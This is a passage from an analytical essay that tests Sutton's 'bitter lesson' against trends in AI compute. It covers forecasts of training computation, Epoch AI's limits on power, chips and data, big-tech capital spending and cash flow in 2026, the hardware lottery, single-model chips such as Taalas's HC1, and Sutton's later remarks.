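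The third argument was about parallelization. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, and each copy of Megatron-Turing, which had 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 GPUs. Chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted whether models like GPT-3 could use significantly more chips at once. Engineers solved this problem fairly quickly, and by 2024 Meta was training Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100 GPUs.

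| Assumption | Carey | Lohn and Musser | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training computation | About 11-fold a year | About 11-fold a year | 4- to 5-fold a year |
| Growth of computation per dollar | 21 to 78% a year | 0 to 41% a year | About 49% a year |
| Most that anyone would spend on a run | $20 billion (company), $200 billion (government) | Probably less than $13 billion in the near term | $500 million for the largest known run |

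In both forecasts, the extrapolated trend failed first. Carey's price assumption was reasonable. Lohn and Musser's was too pessimistic, but this made little difference to their dates. Nobody has yet tested the limits on spending for a single run. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI's trend would have required by then.

Lohn and Musser had suggested that the slowdown "may have already begun", because GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days when it would have needed 20,000 to stay on the trend. They were right about the slowdown, but they wrongly expected researchers to turn partly away from "more compute" and toward better algorithms and specialized applications. Companies did improve their algorithms, but they also kept enlarging their training runs exponentially. There was room for this growth even by the report's own figures. It estimated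 that a GPT-4 a hundred times as large as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million, and that a model nearly six times larger still would cost over $2 billion, which a government could easily afford.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Grok 4's training run was more than twenty times the size of GPT-4's.

The arithmetic behind these forecasts still holds if costs grow more slowly than they assumed. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, then by about 2034 a single training run will cost as much as the US economy produces in a year.

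### Power, chips, data and delays before 2030

By 2024, Epoch AI was assuming that the computation used to train AI models would grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Epoch AI examined whether this was physically possible, but not whether investors would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it might take.

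| Constraint | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run it allows, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within and between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

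The study expected power to become the first constraint. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts, at 1,700 watts for each GPU with its share of the servers and cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, shorter number formats to double that, and training to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

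27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

All US data centers together used about 20 GW on average in 2024. Building gas-fired power stations with carbon capture to run a developer's H100s would add only about 20 percent to the price of the hardware, or 40 percent by 2030. Brooks was right that power would limit AI, but for large training runs the problem is getting enough of it soon enough, because a new transmission line takes about ten years and connecting a new power station to the grid can take five.

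The study's main concerns in chipmaking were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory itself. By contrast, the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process. The memory shortage of 2026 fits this analysis well.

The estimate for data starts from about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, 30 times the largest known training dataset. Under Chinchilla scaling, a developer enlarges the model and the dataset in the same proportion, so 30 times the data supports 30 × 30 = 900 times the computation, or about 8 × 10^28 operations. Images, video and model-written text could raise this estimate.

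Delays matter because the chips must process a batch of data and update the model's weights before starting the next batch. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size, the extra data adds little to each update. The speed of light adds a further delay between distant sites. On an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber around the United States, each update would take at least 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 operations, so distance is unlikely to be the constraint.

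The forecast isn't due until 2030, but it is on course so far. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity, already within the range that the study gave for 2030. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI finds, which is 3.3-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4, fivefold yearly growth would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in early 2029, and fourfold growth would reach it in late 2029. A later Epoch AI study expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. (Epoch AI's older forecast of a plateau in GPU performance and Dettmers's prediction about scaling are not fully due either.)

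### The limit on training time

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and this source may end first. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer. But an early start means using older chips and older methods. If better chips and algorithms together make training g times as productive each year, the result of a run that lasts T years is proportional to T × g^(−T). This is greatest when

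T = 1 ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g, the combined yearly improvement, is about 4. The best length for a training run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than an 8.6-month run that finished on the same day. The interval around this estimate is 6 to 14 months, mainly because the rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain.

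If chips stopped getting cheaper and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the best length would rise to 11 months. Developers would then lose less by starting early, which would give them some extra computation.

The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it will reach the limit in about May 2027 (interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Growth in training computation would then slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers add chips faster than before.

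### Spending and new chips in late 2026

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion, 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025. In January, their combined plans for 2026 were a little over $640 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 also rose, from $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026).

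Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in price-performance gives a rough estimate of how fast purchases of computation are growing:

1.8 × 1.49 ≈ 2.7

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is close to the calculated figure. The calculation also gives 2.5 if it uses the companies' longer trend in spending, 70 percent growth a year. The agreement is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, and other companies buy chips too.

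Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth slowed sharply after that year but did not stop. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, which may be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which went on sale too late to be in the data. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

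### When spending exceeds cash flow

Companies can pay for chips out of their own earnings only while those earnings cover the cost. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, was growing 23 percent. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

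Some companies' free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) turned negative sooner than the trend implied. Epoch AI had projected that this would happen to Alphabet in early 2027 and to Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, after record capital spending of $51.4 billion. Amazon's was also negative, while Microsoft's remained positive.

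Negative free cash flow is different from a loss. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life. The cash is still needed in the meantime, and Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The total is more than four times the shortfall, so investors were still willing to lend to Alphabet on a large scale. FactSet (2026) found in July that all five companies were turning to some mix of debt, new shares and leases.

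Investors were more nervous by the autumn. Meta's shares fell 7 percent on 22 October, after it reported negative free cash flow and declined to say what it would spend in 2027. Phillips (2026) notes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, but argues that the boom now depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets". On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from Intel. AI shares fell further in November.

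Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* listed investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to slow before 2030. So far the companies have hardly changed their plans. In October, Meta raised the lower end of its planned spending for 2026, and Microsoft cut $5 billion only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. If investors did refuse to lend, spending could still grow as fast as cash flow. Purchases of computation would then grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.23 × 1.49), which is well below the recent 2.5-fold but would still double them in about 14 months.

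### Why training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever

Training computation has grown much faster than the number and power of the chips that exist. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, compared with fivefold growth for the largest language-model runs since 2020. Developers made up the difference by training for longer and by using a larger share of the world's chips. Both have limits, and the limit on the share is simple to calculate:

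share after t years = share now × (growth of the user's computation ÷ growth of the world's)^t

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If their share was 20 percent and their computation grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they would use about 80 percent of the total within five years. If the world's grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three.

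Training Grok 4 took a much smaller share, a few tenths of a percent of what the world's AI chips could do in a year, assuming they run at about a third of peak speed. But if the computation used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that run's share doubles every year. In eight or nine years, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world for a whole year, leaving none for experiments or customers.

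Once the leading developers use most of the stock, their computation can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the world would have to multiply its spending on AI hardware by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, every year. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise it expects a slowdown within a few years but no "wall", because a steady budget still buys more and better chips each year.

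*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from an online forum, predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. It now grows fivefold a year, so the slower rate would be 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing, improving price-performance alone would produce almost exactly the lower rate.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that financial analysts similarly expect spending by the largest cloud companies to level off after 2027. The table below estimates how this would affect the world's stock of AI chips. It starts from sales equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. It assumes that price-performance keeps growing by 49 percent a year, chips remain the same share of spending, and none wear out.

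| Year | Capital spending | New chips (million H100 equivalents) | Total stock (million) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 37 | 57 | 2.9-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 78 | 135 | 2.4-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 127 | 263 | 1.9-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 174 | 436 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 283 | 719 | 1.6-fold |

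Analysts badly underestimated 2026, so their figures for 2030 deserve little confidence. The assumption about price-performance is also generous, because part of the 49 percent comes from gains that engineers can't repeat. Even so, the table shows that if budgets stopped growing, the full effect would take years to appear. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, only 3 percent of the projected stock in 2030.

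Supplying the power would be hard but not unprecedented. At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 trillion a year would pay for 20 GW of new data centers. The United States alone added about 25 GW of gas-fired capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. If spending then stayed flat, the stock of computing power would eventually grow about 1.5-fold a year, entirely because of the falling price of computation.

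## Arguments about whether the thesis survives specialized chips and larger budgets

The growth of computation in AI has relied on chips that excel at one kind of arithmetic and on companies that will pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run. Sutton's essay hardly discusses either, and each has given critics an argument. The first is that if the chips suit certain methods better than others, those methods may have won because of the chips and not because they are general. The second is that if only a few rich companies get the extra computation, Sutton's advice may be of little use to anyone else.

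### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks, the type that later transformed image recognition, and backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight. But the processors of the time handled instructions one after another and could fetch only a little data from memory at a time, so they were bad at multiplying matrices. Deep networks worked well only after researchers in the 2000s started using GPUs, which engineers had designed for graphics and video games.

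If she is right, computation doesn't have a single price. On AI Impacts' 2020 figures, a method that used the 16-bit multiply-and-add operations neural networks need would have gained a fivefold advantage in operations per dollar over five years, compared with a method that needed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This would be true even if both methods made equally good use of each operation. Someone looking back could easily mistake that advantage for evidence that the first method was more general.

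The hardware lottery doesn't explain all of Sutton's examples. Statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge in speech recognition decades before anybody trained a network on a GPU. And for much of the period he covers, the tools favored hand-coded knowledge. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules. Hooker points out that LISP and Prolog, the field's main programming languages, suited these systems very well, and that engineers even designed special machines for such languages. Symbolic AI lost despite having this advantage for twenty years, so while hardware can explain why neural networks won so late, it hardly explains why systems built on human knowledge lost.

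Later cases are harder to judge. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing images, build in the idea that objects have parts and can appear rotated. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Sutton would expect networks with so much built-in structure to lose in the long run, and capsule networks have not caught on. But the hardware put them at a disadvantage, so their failure is weak evidence for him. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

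### Special hardware in Sutton's own examples

Brooks had made a related objection, that a special chip commits its owner to one solution and only moves human ingenuity from the software into the hardware. But Sutton objects to programs that contain people's knowledge of the task, and he never claimed that general methods need general-purpose machines. He credits the 1997 chess victory to a simpler, search-based approach "with special hardware and software", so specialized chips contributed to the first case in his essay.

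Deep Blue is still an awkward example for the thesis, because its special chips were useful only for chess. When computers mastered Go twenty years later, the hardware was far less specialized. Google's first TPU ran a network from AlphaGo as well as networks for unrelated services. Lu (2017), in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*, argued for this kind of design. Lu thought the slowing of Moore's law made it tempting to build a different AI machine for every domain, and instead proposed pairing the universal computer with a single "universal learning machine".

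A chip that multiplies matrices comes close to being that machine, but some methods have fared much better on it than others.

| Method | How GPUs and TPUs have run it |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Often well: one reached 93 percent of the first TPU's peak speed |
| Self-play in games | Well: AlphaZero and MuZero trained on TPUs |
| Transformers | Well, although the first matrix instructions are as old as the Transformer |
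| LSTMs | Poorly on the first TPU, at 3 to 4 percent of its peak speed |
| Language models serving one user at a time | Poorly: the chip fetches each weight for a single multiplication |
| Networks with irregular patterns of zeros | Poorly: Nvidia's speed-up needs a regular pattern |
| Capsule networks | Very poorly |

The Transformer is the best evidence against Brooks's expectation that every new machine-learning problem would need new hardware. It was the most important recent change of method in AI, and it ran on hardware designed for earlier networks. Nvidia released its matrix instruction in 2017, the year the Transformer was published, but chips take years to develop, so Nvidia must have designed the instruction before the Transformer appeared.

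The methods that run poorly on specialized chips either use each number too few times after fetching it or need numbers in an unpredictable order. Sutton's own research may soon run into the first problem. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) proposes agents that learn at every moment from a single stream of experience, with no separate training period. Such an agent adjusts its weights after each observation, so the chip has to fetch them for every input, as it does when a language model serves one user. Running many agents on one chip wouldn't help much, because each would soon have different weights.

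Sutton's former student Khurram Javed comes close to describing the problem in these terms, though Sutton himself hasn't. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better, and that the big laboratories are too "locked into a product" to accept that. If continual learning is the better idea, it may have to wait for hardware that happens to suit it, as neural networks did.

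### Who pays for better chips

For decades, AI researchers paid little of the cost of developing the computers they used, because people who bought computers for other reasons had already covered it. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) describe how sales of general-purpose processors funded better ones, which attracted more buyers, until the world had more than two billion PCs.

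Specialized chips rarely made sense in the years when ordinary processors were improving quickly. A chip that is twice as fast as an ordinary processor keeps its lead for less than two years if ordinary processors improve by 48 percent a year, but for nine years if they improve by only 8 percent a year. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a project needs to justify the extra cost of designing them.

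| Speed-up from a special chip | Chips needed when ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Once the largest users leave for special chips, they stop paying to improve the general ones, which then improve more slowly and lose more users. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane, which includes deep learning, and a slow lane. Databases are in the slow lane because their calculations don't suit special chips. Scientists with unusual calculations are there because they need too few chips to justify a design, and some small users are there because they can't coordinate, though their combined demand would be large enough.

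The size of this effect is doubtful. The 8 percent figure comes from the official producer price index for 2008 to 2013, which Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found misleading. At the much faster rate they estimated, specialized chips would have been harder to justify than before. But the speed of a single program did stagnate, so the argument probably holds for users who needed one program to run faster.

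It also gives another reason to doubt the word "inevitably" in Sutton's essay. When PC owners paid for progress in chips, computation got cheaper regardless of what happened in AI. Now a slump in AI would reduce the money available to improve accelerators. Thompson and Spanuth noted that GPUs "still benefited a broad range of applications", but expected later chips to serve fewer applications because small production runs had become worthwhile.

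### A chip for a single model

HC1, the most specialized AI chip so far, appeared in February 2026. Taalas, a Toronto startup, built the weights of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B permanently into the chip's circuits, so it never has to fetch them from separate memory, the step that slows ordinary accelerators. It generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic, reports that the chip is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. These are the seller's own figures, and Bajic concedes that the answers are somewhat worse because the chip stores most weights in very few bits.

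A finished chip runs only the model it was made for, although customers can add small sets of adjustable weights. This is an extreme case of Brooks's lock-in, but replacing the design takes less work than he feared. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. If so, its engineers needed most of their ingenuity only once, to develop a procedure they can reuse for each new model.

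Hard-wired chips need to be produced quickly because models age quickly. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, points out that the hard-wired Llama dated from July 2024, so the chip appeared 19 months after its model. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods alone cut the price of a given score on a science test 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, after 19 months a newer model on ordinary chips would give equally good answers for about a sixth of the price, and a hard-wired chip's twentyfold cost advantage would shrink to about threefold. After a delay of only two months, the advantage would still be more than sixteenfold.

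Larger chipmakers take the idea seriously. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The deal closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion in conditional payments, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Nvidia had already paid about $20 billion for technology from Groq, which also designs chips for running trained models. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*.

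Hard-wired chips do little to weaken the bitter lesson, because they contain only what a network has already learned on more flexible hardware and can't train its successor. They conflict with Sutton's current aims, though, because he considers fixed weights a central defect of today's language models.

### What three years of waiting bring

Sutton's advice depends on how much more computation becomes available around the time a research project ends. Suppose a project takes three years, and the researcher's knowledge of the task improves results as much as ten times the computation would. A rival who uses a general method catches up once the available computation has grown tenfold.

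| Growth in computation | After three years | Time for the rival to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every twenty years (Brooks's figure) | 1.1-fold | 66 years |
| Fixed budget, without the one-time gain from the matrix instruction (23% a year) | 1.9-fold | 11 years |
| Doubling every two years | 2.8-fold | 6.6 years |
| Fixed budget, recent price-performance (49% a year) | 3.3-fold | 5.8 years |
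| Leading language models (5-fold a year) | 125-fold | 1.4 years |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a six-month doubling time for notable systems in general. At that rate, the three-year gain in the last row would still be 64-fold, so the large gain doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

Sutton's advice is clearly right for a company at the frontier, where a hand-built advantage disappears before the project is half finished. For a university group with a fixed budget, competing with similar groups, the same advantage lasts almost three years after the project ends, which is long enough to publish the work and perhaps to build a career on it.

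But university groups also compete with companies. A company's general method will overtake a group's hand-built one in 1.4 years, whether or not the group gets more computation. Sutton's warning therefore applies to everyone, even though only a few can follow his advice to use more computation.

At current rates, the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows as much in a year as the frontier's does in three months. If a group can afford a leading training run one year and its budget stays fixed, it is nine months behind the next year and three years behind after four. Brooks's 2019 complaint about university departments therefore applies even more today. One of his readers suggested that students invent something unusual that people need, so that big companies would pay to develop it.

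Small groups can get some of the benefits of large budgets by renting specialized chips from cloud companies and building on models that companies publish. Taalas made its first product with 24 people and $30 million because Meta had already paid to train Llama. But small groups have no say in what the large companies train or whether those companies keep publishing their models.

### Capital in place of ingenuity

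Casado (2025) argues in *Bitter Economics* that because of the bitter lesson, AI companies can "turn large amounts of capital into working solutions". Ordinary software projects can't absorb money this way, since adding programmers often makes a project slower and more complicated, and too much funding tends to harm a startup. In AI, a small team can usefully spend large sums on chips and data. Casado adds that this will hold only "until we hit the next wall of complexity". He works for the venture capital firm a16z, which makes money by investing in such companies, so he has an interest in his argument being true.

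Casado attributes the growth in computation partly to Moore's law and partly to the number of GPUs that companies can use together, so his argument requires only that more computation become available, whether or not it gets cheaper. He also adds a condition missing from Sutton's essay, that the result has to be useful enough to recoup its cost. Researchers who depend on larger budgets rather than falling prices can't just wait for more computation, because they have to persuade somebody to pay for every increase.

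Larger budgets also change how much human effort is worth. Suppose an engineer costs $500,000 a year. If a training run costs $1 million, ten times the computation costs an extra $9 million, enough to employ 18 engineers for a year. For a $500 million run like Grok 4's, the same increase costs an extra $4.5 billion, enough for 9,000 engineers. If computation had grown only because it got cheaper, the run would still cost $1 million, and the increase would still cost as much as 18 engineers. The more a company relies on larger budgets rather than cheaper computation, the more it should pay people to find ways of saving computation, which is close to Brooks's advice to count the total cost.

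This does not have to mean returning to hand-coded knowledge, because methods such as Chinchilla scaling save computation without it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", but that they must scale with computation. A company can therefore hire thousands of clever people and still follow the bitter lesson, depending on what they work on.

### What Sutton has said since 2019

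Sutton seems never to have answered Brooks's objection about Moore's law, and he has continued to assume that the trend holds. The Alberta Plan relies on "Moore's law and its generalizations" to bring steady exponential increases in computer power. Sutton and his colleagues add that this power is never infinite, and that using it efficiently becomes more important as it grows, because computer power then determines more of an agent's performance. This is close to Brooks's concern about cost, but they want efficiency because computation is so valuable, and they don't suggest that growth in computer power might slow.

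Sutton's forecasts rely on the same trend. In 2022 he put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, rising each year after that as computing gets cheaper, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022). The slides of his much older talk give the same 25 percent by 2030, so the debate about hardware had not changed his estimate. At another talk, described in mastermaq's *Edmonton is a world leader in the science of artificial intelligence*, he said that AI is unlike other sciences because of Moore's law, and illustrated this with Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing prices. Brooks had criticized an updated version of that chart in 2017.

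In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized the bitter lesson as a preference for techniques that exploit exponentially growing computation, and Sutton agreed. Patel then asked whether hand-tailored solutions might become worthwhile again once AI systems could do AI research, since the number of researchers would then grow along with computation. Sutton doubted that the question made sense, but he also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". Sutton conceded more than Brooks had asked for, but for reasons unrelated to chips.

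Sutton's most specific statement about hardware dates from 2026. Oak Lab hopes to run a mind with a trillion parameters on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more power, but that it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported this estimate with a calculation. If computers improve twofold every 18 months, they improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. He called this "a standard improvement".

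The arithmetic is right, but the assumed rate of improvement is very doubtful. Sutton's old slides give 18 months as the doubling time for computer power per $1,000, but the calculation depends on computation per watt. Dally attributes only a threefold gain in twelve years to better transistors. At that pace, the 2,000 watts would fall to about 800 in a decade. The remaining 40-fold reduction would have to come from better chip designs and algorithms, and chip designers have already used up several of their largest one-time gains.

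Sutton shows little enthusiasm for larger budgets. When his hosts asked why AI laboratories don't use energy more efficiently, he joked that they use lots of it to show they are "real men".
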